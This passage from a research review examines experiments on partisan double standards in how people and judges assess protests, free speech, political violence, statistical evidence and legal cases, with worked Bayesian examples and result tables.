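Subtracting the acceptance of pro-restriction protest from the acceptance of anti-restriction protest gives *a_L* = 0.90 for the liberals and *a_R* = −0.24 for the conservatives. Then:

- congeniality effect = (0.90 + 0.24)/2 = 0.57
- version effect = (0.90 − 0.24)/2 = 0.33

Reimer and colleagues describe the double standard as stronger among liberals. That is right if the two protests were equally strong cases. But if the protest against restrictions was the stronger case by 0.33, both camps had the same bias of 0.57. The data fit both explanations equally well. People in both camps might well have seen less need to block a road in support of restrictions that the Court was about to allow anyway.

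Liberals were also more united on abortion than conservatives. On a five-point scale of support for restricting it, where 3 is neutral, liberals averaged 1.28 and conservatives only 3.77, with a much wider spread. Many of the conservatives evidently had no strong wish for restrictions, and some must have opposed them, so the "congenial" protest was not congenial to everyone in that camp. If bias grows in proportion to a person's distance from neutral, at the same rate on both sides, a version effect of 0.11 would be enough to explain the results, instead of 0.33. Researchers who divide judges by ideology may partly be measuring how firmly each camp agrees on the issue, so it would help to divide them by their opinion of the cause.

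Gender had a small effect. Women were 0.14 standard deviations more accepting of protests against restrictions than the other combinations of judge and cause would predict, though the interval around this estimate reached zero. Ideology outweighed gender, since conservative women favoured the protest for restrictions and liberal women favoured the one against them. The three experiments suggest that people judging a protest care much more about its political direction than about whether the protesters belong to their own class, race or gender. However, the experiments cover only three causes in two highly polarised countries.

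### Free speech as a principle and in particular cases

*Tolerance for the Free Speech of Outgroup Partisans* (Carlos, Sheagley and Taylor, 2023) reports two experiments in a nationally representative survey of about 2,500 people. Participants rated their agreement with statements that expressed a principle without describing any incident. In one experiment, some people rated a statement that they would never support restricting their own or anyone else's freedom of speech. Others rated the same statement with the addition "even if" it meant that Democrats could say hurtful things online, or with the same addition about Republicans. In the other experiment, the statement opposed all censorship on college campuses, and the addition was about a campus speaker who presented only liberal or only conservative views.

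| Judges and topic | Difference between the two versions, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Republicans, hurtful speech online | 0.03 (p = .77) |
| Republicans, campus speaker | 0.17 (p = .13) |
| Democrats, campus speaker | 0.15 (p = .10) |
| Independents, campus speaker | 0.39 (p < .001) |

Neither party's members were significantly more protective of speech from their own side in either experiment. Only independents showed a clear difference, opposing censorship of liberal speakers more than censorship of conservative ones. This could be because the liberal version was easier to defend, for instance if "only conservative perspectives" sounded more extreme to them, though independents can also have political leanings.

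Other changes to the statement did affect responses. Support for free speech dropped among both Republicans and Democrats when the statement mentioned hurtful remarks. For speech on campus, both groups became more opposed to censorship when the statement mentioned a speaker's political perspective. Carlos and colleagues suggest that people who read only about "any form of speech" may have been thinking of something worse than a one-sided lecture. Republicans were also more protective of speech than Democrats to begin with, by 0.67 points in general and 0.49 on campus. In a survey only about speech by Republicans, that general difference could easily have looked like partisanship.

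The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.1 points, so the experiments could have missed own-side effects of about 0.2 points online and somewhat more on campus. Answers to the plain statement about free speech had a standard deviation of 1.1, so effects of this size would be 0.2 standard deviations or slightly more. An effect as large as the liberals' 0.90 in the abortion experiment would have been clear, but one like the conservatives' 0.24 might have been missed.

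The wording probably helped people to be consistent. Anyone who agrees that they would *never* restrict speech has committed themselves before reaching the name of a party. The statement also describes no speaker, remark or victim, so people have no details to interpret. When Eftedal and Thomsen gave people concrete cases, their first verdicts followed their politics. A person can therefore endorse free speech for both parties and still decide that a particular opponent's speech is a threat, just as Kahan and colleagues' jurors did when judging whether protesters had blocked people.

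Carlos and colleagues point to a similar gap in their own results. Democrats and Republicans reacted alike to the word "hurtful", but they may have been thinking of different remarks. They could therefore give the same answers to an abstract question and still treat actual speakers unequally. A mirrored pair that states the remark in full and changes only its political direction would test this better than one that leaves readers to imagine the remark.

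### Excusing and punishing political violence

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether people judge violence by a partisan double standard. Violence might be expected to produce less disagreement than blocked roads or offensive speech. Kertzer, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found in *If Abortions Aren't Safe, Neither Are You* that Americans see violent tactics in abortion politics as fundamentally different from conventional protest.

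*Mind the gap*, a survey experiment set at a political rally, varied the party of the attacker, the party of the victim and how seriously the victim had provoked the attack. Democrats and Republicans were both substantially biased, to about the same degree. Strong partisans were nearly three times as likely to justify violence against the other party as violence against their own.

Phillips, Munis and colleagues (2025), in *When Push Comes to Shove*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from two conjoint experiments, which randomly vary many features of each person described. In the scenario, a protest in the state capital had turned violent and the police had made arrests. Acts against property ranged from graffiti to arson, and acts against people ranged from a threat to a serious injury with a weapon. In one experiment, 3,402 people each chose punishments for five offenders. In the other,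 3,065 people saw pairs of offenders and had to let one of each pair go free.

The act itself had the largest effect on punishment. Participants chose jail for 55% of the mildest acts, and were 25 percentage points more likely to choose it for moderately severe acts and 37 points more likely for the most severe. Average sentences rose from just under a year to about four years. Republicans and Democrats ranked the acts in much the same order, with a few exceptions. For example, Republicans gave people who had punched a police officer sentences about eight months longer than Democrats did.

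The offender's party also mattered, though much less. Participants were 2.4 points more likely to jail an offender from the other party than one from their own, and gave offenders from the other party about four extra months. When they had to free one of two offenders, they were 6 points more likely to free someone from their own party. Those who felt equally warm towards both parties made no such distinction.

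Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how the research is reported. Cardiff University's *Americans overwhelmingly support punishing political violence but partisan bias apparent* (2025) emphasises bias, while Dolan's *Voters from both parties largely agree on how to punish acts* (2026) emphasises agreement. Both accurately describe the research by Phillips and colleagues. People in both parties can agree that arson is worse than graffiti and still give shorter sentences to arsonists from their own side.

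The rest of the gap probably reflects the designs.

| | Rally experiment | Conjoint experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Party label | On the attacker and the victim | On the offender only |
| Other details that varied | How severe the provocation was | The act and seven personal details, from age to number of children |
| Question | Was the violence justified? | What punishment, or whom to release? |
| Reported difference | Nearly threefold among strong partisans | 2.4 to 6 points among all participants |

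A threefold difference can look much larger than it is. If the share of people who justify violence rises from 5% to 14%, it nearly triples, but 86% still reject the violence. Log-odds allow a fairer comparison because they put changes from low and high starting points on the same scale. A nearly threefold difference is a shift of at least 1 in log-odds, whatever the starting point. In the conjoint experiments, differences of 2.4 and 6 points are shifts of about 0.13 and 0.24. Careless answers probably make the measured effect too small. If the choices were as noisy as in the eight conjoint studies that Clayton and colleagues reran, the true figure for releases would be 8 or 9 points, or roughly 0.35 in log-odds. The shift among the rally experiment's strong partisans is still about three times as large.

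Restricting the comparison to strong partisans accounts for some of that. In the experiment on releases, the bias also grew with how much more warmly participants felt towards one party than the other. The figures of 2.4 and 6 points are averages that include people with hardly any preference between the parties.

The party labels may matter as well. A fight between a Democrat and a Republican gives the reader an ally and an opponent. In the conjoint experiments, the target was a police officer, a counter-protester, a small business or a government building, and the reader never learned the counter-protester's party. Phillips and colleagues also left the subject of the protest vague. A registered Republican might have been marching for almost anything, so a Republican reader had less reason to sympathise.

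The type of question may also affect the results. People asked whether an attack was justified have to weigh the provocation, and their judgment can depend on who provoked whom. When choosing a sentence, people know what the offender did and are told to assume a guilty verdict. Phillips and colleagues also asked how likely it was that each offender had been protesting for a good cause, and the offenders' identities affected these answers somewhat more than the choice of punishment. That fits the results with the protest film, where jurors had to infer from a crowd's behaviour whether it meant to persuade or to intimidate.

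The two designs differ in several ways at once, so neither separates these explanations. A researcher could separate them by naming both people's parties in every version, asking half the participants whether the attack was justified and the other half to choose a sentence for the attacker, and randomly including or omitting the provocation. If the bias stayed large when participants chose sentences for an unprovoked attack, the party labels would explain more of the gap than the question or the provocation.

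## Results when people judge evidence and arguments

People can apply a double standard to reasoning as well as to conduct. To test for this, the mirrored versions of a question differ only in the conclusion of the study or argument. Judging an AI debate is more like evaluating a study or argument than ruling on a protest, because the judge must decide which side has the better evidence and arguments.

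In the classic experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave 48 students invented studies of whether capital punishment deters murder. Half the students strongly supported it and half strongly opposed it. The researchers kept the studies' methods the same but varied whether the results indicated that capital punishment reduces murder or increases it. On average, both groups thought a study was better research when its result agreed with their view. After reading evidence on both sides, the students also said they had become more convinced of their original views.

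Later experiments found the same bias in ratings, but it was much smaller. Ditto and colleagues express the size of the earlier effect as a correlation of .64, the second largest in their collection of 51 experiments. Five later experiments on capital punishment in the same collection produced correlations between .08 and .29.

### One table of numbers with two sets of labels

People can reasonably disagree about how good a study is, so a difference in ratings is hard to call a mistake. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a working paper that a journal published in 2017, used a problem with a correct answer instead. They told some of their 1,111 American participants that researchers had compared cities that banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that did not. The participants saw a table of results and had to say whether crime was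 more likely to rise or to fall in the cities with a ban. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) illustrates the problem with these numbers:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and 84% of those without one (107 of 128), so the data support the ban. Most people notice only that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, or that it rose in 223 cities with a ban and 107 without one, and conclude that the ban made crime worse. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

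Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column labels swapped, so that the numbers counted against the ban. Two further versions replaced the ban with a skin cream and crime with a rash. Each person saw only one of the four tables. Everyone also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers.

Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, people who scored higher on numeracy did better, and politics made no difference. On the handgun ban problem, numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer fit their politics. The next table gives the estimated advantage of someone who answered seven numeracy questions correctly over someone who answered three, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

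| Judge | Correct answer congenial | Correct answer uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

As a result, highly numerate partisans disagreed more than less numerate ones. Among the highly numerate, people whose side the correct answer favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than their opponents. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points.

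Kahan and colleagues explained this as selective effort. A supporter of gun control who at first glance thinks the ban failed has a reason to look again, and needs some skill with numbers to find the mistake. An opponent of gun control likes the first impression and stops there. The researchers argued that this can even serve a person's interests, because one voter's mistaken belief about gun laws has almost no effect on crime, while disagreeing with friends and coworkers about guns can damage those relationships.

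The evidence for the claim about numerate people was never very strong. The difference between 45 and 25 points has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban had failed, perhaps because many people across the political spectrum expected that result. In the collection by Ditto and colleagues, this experiment has a bias of .07 for liberals and .35 for conservatives. A shared expectation could produce this gap even without a difference in bias between the camps.

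### What the replications changed

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans. Kahan and a co-author had attributed earlier failures to small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative panel and checked with one of the original researchers that it was good enough. They kept the original numbers but applied them to five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

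Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). Higher numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the estimated own-side advantage was actually smaller in the more numerate half (2 points) than in the less numerate half (19 points), although the difference was not statistically significant.

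According to Stagnaro and colleagues, six independent teams failed to reproduce the numeracy finding, three had mixed results, and one, in Australia, reproduced it. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that people generally favoured answers that suited their views, but did not find that numerate people did so more. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project website, questioned whether that experiment was a convincing replication. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) also found the general bias but no greater polarisation among the numerate, in a study of 746 Western Europeans who read about immigration.

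One replication, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no political bias. In it, 1,114 Americans read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every version. All of these topics had divided the parties, so a political topic does not guarantee the effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) calls the science "hardly settled". There is now reasonable support for the general bias, but not for the claim that numerate people are especially prone to it.

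Part of the general bias may come from people who never work out what the table means. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues replaced gun control with a question about whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for Islamic extremism. Participants tried the problem once, then saw it again with help. In the first experiment, with 974 people in Britain, the help was a text explaining how to do the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the researchers added the percentages to the table, which reduced the bias substantially.

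Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that people who find a calculation too much trouble rely on what they already believe about the topic. When mirrored versions are compared, this would look like a double standard because opposing camps start with opposing beliefs. But someone who wanted a particular answer would also find it harder to defend once the table showed 75% and 84%, so the experiment does not show whether people were relying on their beliefs or protecting them.

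### Syllogisms with political conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are, regardless of whether the premises really are true. Consider this one:

> Every just law protects the vulnerable. Laws that ban abortion protect the vulnerable. Therefore laws that ban abortion are just.

The argument is invalid, because a law could protect the vulnerable and still be unjust for some other reason. Replacing "ban" with "permit" gives an equally invalid argument for the other side. Someone asked to assess only the logic should reject both, whatever they think about abortion.

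Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) used political syllogisms in three studies, published as *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*. Liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting bad logic in arguments for the other side's conclusions, and both tended to reject valid arguments whose conclusions they opposed. Irving and colleagues worried that the judges of AI debates might show this same belief bias.

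Syllogisms are useful because their validity does not depend on what anyone believes about abortion. But beliefs can still help people judge validity. A valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so someone who accepts both premises and is certain that the conclusion is false should judge the argument invalid. People who cannot follow the logic can therefore sometimes get the right answer by asking whether the conclusion is true. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion, though, so believing the conclusion is no reason to judge the argument valid. So accepting an invalid argument for a conclusion one likes is better evidence of faulty reasoning than rejecting a valid argument for a conclusion one dislikes.

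Everyday arguments rarely have such a clear standard. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann studied how people rate the quality of ordinary arguments about disputed political claims. PsyPost reported the study under the headline *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Statements in an AI debate will often resemble these arguments more than syllogisms.

### Fifty-one experiments combined

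When Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a website about morality, Democrats said the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans said the reverse. To find out whether either side was right, the researchers combined 51 experiments with a total of 18,815 participants. Some experiments reversed the content, such as the result of a study, and others reversed the source, such as the party proposing a policy. A positive correlation means that people favoured their own side.

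| | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Expected range of true effects in 95% of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps together | .245 | .208 to .280 | .003 to .486 |
| Liberals | .235 | .192 to .276 | −.038 to .508 |
| Conservatives | .255 | .205 to .304 | −.059 to .569 |

A correlation of .245 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the ratings of congenial and uncongenial versions, if equal numbers of people see each. The average is clearly above zero, and the two camps are biased to a very similar degree. The last column matters more to anyone planning a new test, because a new topic might show almost no bias or twice the average. Ditto and colleagues could not explain this variation. Bias was about equally large whether the experimenters changed the content (.236) or the source (.251), and scientific data did not reduce it.

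The true average may be somewhat lower. The 42 published experiments averaged .266 and the nine unpublished ones .139, a statistically significant difference. Because journals are more likely to publish striking results, other small effects may have gone unreported, although a standard check for missing studies found no sign of this. Liberals and conservatives were also close in the unpublished experiments, so the similarity between them does not depend on publication in the same way.

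In a later experiment, Guay and Johnston (2022) tested whether the camps differ in politically motivated reasoning. They found "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis", as quoted in Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues' replication report on the study.

### When unequal ratings are rational

In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost criticised the choice of topics and also objected to calling the results bias. They argued that it is rational to judge new information by what one already believes, and that researchers cannot identify bias without some standard of accuracy.

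Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives an intuitive example. A friend in Berkeley says she saw a coyote near her house, and the writer believes her. If she said she had seen a polar bear, he would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. Nobody would call doubting the second report a double standard, even though the witness and the type of evidence are the same.

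The same thing can happen with political studies. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that a gun law reduces crime. He thinks that half of all studies on the subject are sound, and that sound studies reach the right conclusion 90% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. He then reads about a study and cannot tell from its method whether it is sound.

A sound study will support the law if the law works and the study is right, or if the law does not work and the study is wrong:

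- chance that a sound study supports the law = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- chance that an unsound study supports the law = 0.5

Since he thinks sound and unsound studies are equally common, Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives:

- chance that the study is sound if it supports the law = 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5) = 60%
- chance that the study is sound if it contradicts the law = 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5) = 34%

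The judge rates the same study about 25 points higher when he agrees with its result, even though he doesn't want either answer to be true. An opponent who is 80% sure that the law does *not* work will give the opposite ratings. A researcher who compared the two would find a congeniality effect of 25 points and no version effect. Equal partisan bias on both sides would produce the same pattern.

The gap depends on how confident the judge is to begin with.

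| How sure the judge is of the claim | Rating if the study supports it | Rating if the study contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% |

If one camp were 95% sure of a claim and the other 60% sure of the opposite, the first would look about five times as biased, even though its confidence might be well founded. Baron and Jost believed that liberals in the United States generally reason better, and if liberals had better evidence on some topic, a larger gap in their ratings could reflect knowledge. Ditto and his co-authors replied that accuracy and rationality differ. One camp may hold more accurate beliefs because it reasons better, or only because its news sources happen to be more accurate. This is a good reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of reasoning, but different levels of confidence could still cause different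 ratings.

### Where rational doubt stops

A person who believes in the law should still take evidence against it into account. In the example, the person starts out 80% confident. A contradictory study should lower that to 63%, and a supportive one should raise it to 90%. Reading one of each should leave the person at 80%.

He goes wrong if he counts his belief twice. Suppose he first uses it to decide that the contradictory study is only 34% likely to be sound and the supportive one 60% likely, then combines those ratings with his original belief as if they came from examining the methods. The contradictory study reduces his confidence only to 70%. After reading one study of each kind, he is 87% sure, while an opponent who makes the same mistake falls from 20% to 13%. They are further apart after seeing mixed evidence, as Lord and colleagues' students said they were. But those students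 were describing how their own views had changed, which is less reliable than measuring their views before and after.

Ditto and his co-authors replied to Baron and Jost that Bayes's theorem shows how to combine a prior belief with new evidence, but not how strong the evidence is. They argued that people should judge its strength by other criteria, such as the quality of the method, because someone who trusted evidence only when it matched his beliefs could never discover that he was wrong. Their collection therefore included only experiments that asked people to evaluate the information itself, not just to give a general opinion afterwards.

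This answers part of the objection. A person who rates a study's visible method, such as its sample and control group, has no reason to change the rating when the result changes. But someone judging whether the study is sound overall, which depends partly on flaws they can't see, may reasonably take the result into account. People who see the word "valid" on a questionnaire could take it to refer to the visible method or to overall soundness.

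The reply also reported a survey of 401 people, each of whom read about one type of result. Of those who read that people rate a study's methods more highly when its result suits their politics, 98% called this bias. Of those who read that people rate the same essay more highly when it is attributed to a man, 95% called this bias. The survey shows that few people openly defend such ratings as a sensible use of background knowledge. The respondents may still be wrong to call them bias, since most people would presumably not see bias in doubting a report of a polar bear.

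### Measuring beliefs and asking better questions

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticised the standard experiment for changing two things at once. Reversing a study's conclusion makes it less welcome to one camp and also less consistent with what that camp already believed. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), they measured people's factual beliefs and separated the influence of those beliefs from that of political identity. Identity still affected how people judged the evidence. However, people with stronger reasoning skills relied more on their earlier beliefs, but not more on their political identity. This offers another explanation for the original numeracy result, because people may recheck a conclusion that looks wrong to them even when they have nothing to gain from a different one.

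Stagnaro and colleagues also allowed for prior beliefs in their replication, which reduced the own-side advantage only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Agreement with prior beliefs had a separate effect of 6.1 points. This is some of the best evidence that expectations do not fully explain the own-side advantage, especially as participants had to say what the table showed, not whether gun control works.

Statistical adjustment for people's beliefs can remove too little or too much. If the questionnaire measures beliefs imprecisely, the adjustment will leave some of their influence behind, and the researcher may mistake it for partisanship. Partisanship may also have shaped the beliefs, for instance by determining which news people read, and the adjustment then removes part of the bias it was meant to isolate. Ditto and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which researchers have to change some information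 to make a conclusion welcome or unwelcome, but that information can always give readers another reason to change their judgement. Some experiments outside politics have come closer to a solution by giving people equal expectations while varying what they would like to be true.

Researchers can also ask people to rate a study's method before revealing its result. Suppose the judge in the example rates a study 50% likely to be sound, then learns that it contradicts him. His confidence in the law justifies lowering the rating to 34%. Even complete certainty would justify lowering it only to 17% (0.1/0.6). If he accepts the other numbers in the example but lowers the rating to 5%, his beliefs about the law cannot explain the whole drop. If he now complains about a small sample he knew about from the start, researchers can ask why it did not bother him before.

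A fuller description of the method also helps. If it leaves the judge 95% sure that the study is sound before he sees the result, his rating should be 97% after a supportive result and 91% after a contradictory one. The rational gap shrinks from about 25 points to 6, so a large gap in actual ratings is harder to justify. Many surveys describe the study in one sentence, which gives readers little besides the conclusion to judge it by.

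### Why rules about conduct are less exposed

The argument from prior beliefs applies less to questions about rights, because the facts are given and the judge has to decide what is allowed. Someone may be 95% sure that banning abortion would be wrong, but that does not make it more likely that a peaceful sit-in against abortion broke the law. The judge may still think the justice of the cause is a relevant difference, but that is a moral claim, which he has to defend with moral reasons rather than probabilities.

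Ditto and his co-authors give three examples of judgements that they think prior beliefs can hardly justify. In the first, people decided whether an unclear mark on a ballot was a valid vote. In the other two, they judged a dirty campaign trick and the protest film. A voter may expect her party's candidate to be more popular, but that is a poor reason to count a mark for him and reject the same mark for his opponent. She may also expect the other party to play more dirty tricks, but that expectation doesn't make the same trick any dirtier when the other party plays it.

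The results are less uniform than the argument implies. In the collection of 51 experiments, the correlation is .37 for the film study, .19 for the campaign trick study, and .04 for the ballot study. The ballot study is perhaps the clearest of the three in principle, but with 100 participants, its correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

Prior beliefs could also matter most in the film example, because jurors had to infer what the protesters intended. A juror who believes that protesters at abortion clinics often block the door might interpret an ambiguous movement as an attempt to block it, just as a birdwatcher identifies a blurry shape partly by knowing which birds live nearby. Such an inference can be rational but still unfair, and courts forbid some inferences of this kind because they want a verdict on what these protesters did, not on what similar people usually do.

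Results on policy questions are even harder to interpret as evidence of a double standard. The largest effect in the collection, .70, comes from an experiment in which Geoffrey Cohen (2003) told 79 people that either Democrats or Republicans in Congress supported a welfare policy. People liked the same policy better when told that their own party supported it. Ditto and his co-authors accept that following a trusted party can be a sensible shortcut for someone who knows little about welfare. People have less need for that shortcut when asked whether police may clear a sit-in, because the question describes the conduct directly.

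Applying a written rule about conduct still requires predictions when the rule mentions a risk. In the pair about campus talks, the police say they can keep everyone safe, but readers may not believe them. A conservative might expect left-wing protesters to overwhelm the police at one talk, and a progressive might expect violence from the speaker's supporters at the other. The writer can reduce this problem by describing what happened instead of asking for a decision in advance. For example, the writer could state that the talk went ahead safely and ask whether the university would have been entitled to cancel it based on the information it had.

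If the question has to be about the future, the researcher can ask judges how likely they think violence is in each version. If judges think violence is equally likely in both versions but still give different verdicts, their predictions don't explain the difference. The researcher should collect these predictions before mentioning cancellation, so that the verdicts can't influence them.

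## Whether training, principles or instructions make verdicts match

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, who rarely have to apply a rule to someone they dislike. Judges do this as part of their job, but about three quarters of Americans think judges' political views influence their decisions, according to polls cited by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* To test whether they do, the researchers gave two mirrored legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each person saw one version of each problem.

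### Water in the desert and a leak by a police officer

The first problem concerned a law against leaving junk or debris in a national wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. In one version they were aid workers who wanted people crossing the border illegally to have water. In the other they were construction workers who planned to drink the water themselves while building a fence to keep such people out. Participants had to decide whether the containers counted as junk or debris.

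In the second problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information, and the law made it a crime to "knowingly violate" a ban on doing so. He knew the information was confidential but said he had not known about the ban, and participants had to decide whether that was a defence. In one version, he had warned a centre offering information on abortion that a job applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, he had warned a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives to abortion about an applicant from a pro-choice group.

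Both laws were ambiguously worded, and the defendants' politics had no bearing on what the laws meant. Kahan and colleagues classified participants by the same two cultural scales as in the protest film experiment. Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. For egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The congeniality effect is the average of these 36-point and 22-point gaps, or 29 points.

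The next table gives the researchers' estimates of this effect for people one standard deviation from the average on both scales, with 95% margins of error. A positive number means people favoured their own side.

| Group | Water containers | Police leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
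| Judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

The judges were clearly less partisan than the public on these problems, but a bias of up to 7 points towards their own side remains plausible. The data were about 20 times as likely with no bias as with a 10-point bias, but only about three times as likely as with a 5-point bias. Even a few points can matter, since an offender's party shifted the public's decisions by only 2.4 to 6 points in the experiments on punishing political violence.

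The police leak is also a weak test of trained people, because most of them thought the law was clear. Among lawyers, 95% of egalitarian individualists ruled against the officer when he had helped the anti-abortion centre and 88% when he had helped the other one, compared with 82% and 83% of hierarchical communitarians. The congeniality effect was therefore 4 points, against 11 in the public's raw percentages. In log-odds, however, the effect was about 0.5 for lawyers and 0.45 for the public. Each of the lawyers' percentages is based on only about 25 people, so their effect could easily be due to chance. Even so, the similar log-odds make the lawyers' small gap in percentage points poor evidence that they resist bias. The water problem is more informative because the lawyers were more divided on it. Between 25% and 40% of them found a violation, depending on outlook and version, and the congeniality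 effect was close to zero on either scale.

The law students' results are too imprecise to show whether the students were unbiased or as biased as the public. In the water problem, students of both outlooks judged the aid workers more harshly than the construction workers, so the version effect (19 points) was larger than the congeniality effect (8 points).

Kahan and colleagues attribute the lawyers' and judges' results to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called situation sense. On this account, lawyers learn through long practice to recognise types of case and notice the facts that matter in each, much as experienced chess players recognise positions. The skill should then be of little use outside the law. The same judges and lawyers, like the public, were divided along cultural lines over the dangers of global warming and legal marijuana. Their training had therefore not made them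 impartial in general, which fits the mixed evidence on whether numeracy protects against bias.

The evidence that training caused the difference is indirect, because people were not randomly assigned to become lawyers. The judges were volunteers, mostly recruited at judicial conferences, who knew they were taking part in a study of legal reasoning. The comparison also used only two problems.

Other experiments have found that judges favour litigants they sympathise with. Kahan and colleagues think these findings may reflect sympathies that judges of all political views share, which would be a version effect and not partisan bias. They also accept that judges' politics will influence decisions where the law calls for a value judgement. They cite a study by Redding and Reppucci, in which judges' politics predicted whether they thought the death penalty was constitutional, but not whether they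 would admit evidence about its deterrent effect.

### How Supreme Court justices vote on speech

Questions of free speech often call for such value judgements, and the US Supreme Court's record on them is much less flattering. *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?* (Epstein, Parker and Segal, 2018) analysed 4,644 votes by 33 justices in the 530 free-expression cases that the Court decided after argument between its 1953 and 2014 terms. It measured each justice's ideology with a standard score based on newspaper editorials from the time of the nomination, so the score did not depend on the votes. It also coded the speech in each case as liberal or conservative. Anti-war protest, union speech, association with communist groups and challenges to obscenity laws counted as liberal. Advertising, anti-abortion protest and challenges to anti-discrimination laws counted as conservative.

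| Justices | Votes for liberal speech | Votes for conservative speech | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 76.3% | 54.7% | 21.6 |
| Moderate | 37.7% | 54.7% | −17.0 |
| Conservative | 37.6% | 57.1% | −19.5 |

For the liberal and conservative justices, the usual formulas give a congeniality effect of about 21 points and a version effect of 1 point. The congeniality effect is larger at the ideological extremes. In cases about laws that restricted conservative speech, the statistical model puts the most liberal justices' chance of supporting the speaker at 92% for liberal speech and 52% for conservative speech. For the most conservative justices, the figures are 12% and 45%.

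In the raw percentages, liberal justices were more likely than conservative ones to protect liberal speech but slightly less likely to protect conservative speech. Political scientists usually describe liberal justices as the stronger defenders of free speech, which these figures support only for liberal speech. All the justices had sworn to uphold the same First Amendment, and they normally explain their decisions in published opinions that later litigants can quote against them. If a written principle and a public record were enough to produce equal treatment, the gap should have been much smaller.

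Unlike mirrored questions, real cases with liberal and conservative speakers also differ in what the speakers said, where they said it and which law they had broken. Suppose one justice believes that advertising deserves less protection than political speech, and another believes that obscenity deserves none. Even if each applies his rule to everyone, the first will vote against many conservative speakers and the second against many liberal ones. The researchers' model accounts for whether the speech was written, spoken or symbolic and whether the law was federal, but it has no variable for advertising or obscenity. If liberal justices tend to hold the first belief and conservatives the second, part of the 21 points reflects a disagreement about law. This explanation fits cases about protests outside abortion clinics less well, because those protests are ordinary political speech. Epstein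 and colleagues note that in those cases the conservative justices have tended to side with the protesters and the liberals with the government.

It is hard to tell from the votes which camp is more biased. If the moderate justices were neutral, their 17-point preference for conservative speech would reflect how much stronger the conservative speakers' cases were. The liberals' bias would then be about 39 points and the conservatives' only 2 or 3. But the moderates may have leaned right on speech, and the three groups did not all hear the same cases because the justices served at different times.

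Classifying the speech also takes judgement. For example, Epstein and colleagues counted a white supremacist prisoner's membership of a racist group as conservative speech, while a critic of an earlier version of the study thought the case should count as liberal because the speaker was a prisoner. Epstein, Parker and Segal replied in *A Response to a Critique of Our Study on In-Group Bias* (2014) that the critic had examined only about a quarter of 1,548 coding decisions and had not chosen them at random. They later recoded the votes by who was speaking instead of what was said. About 81% of the codes stayed the same, and the main result held. It also held in the 251 cases that raised no legal issue except the First Amendment. This rules out some coding mistakes as the explanation, but not differences between the cases themselves.

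The two studies of judges do not contradict each other. State judges interpreted two statutes in which the defendants' politics were irrelevant, while the Supreme Court justices interpreted a broad constitutional right that leaves more room for their own values. The Court also chooses most of its cases, and often takes those on which lower courts have disagreed. If judges from both camps agreed on nine speech disputes out of ten and only the tenth reached the Court, a 20-point gap there would be a 2-point gap across all disputes. Kahan and colleagues make this objection to studies of real votes in general. Epstein and colleagues reply that judges in experiments, who read a short invented case at a conference, may not behave as they would in court.

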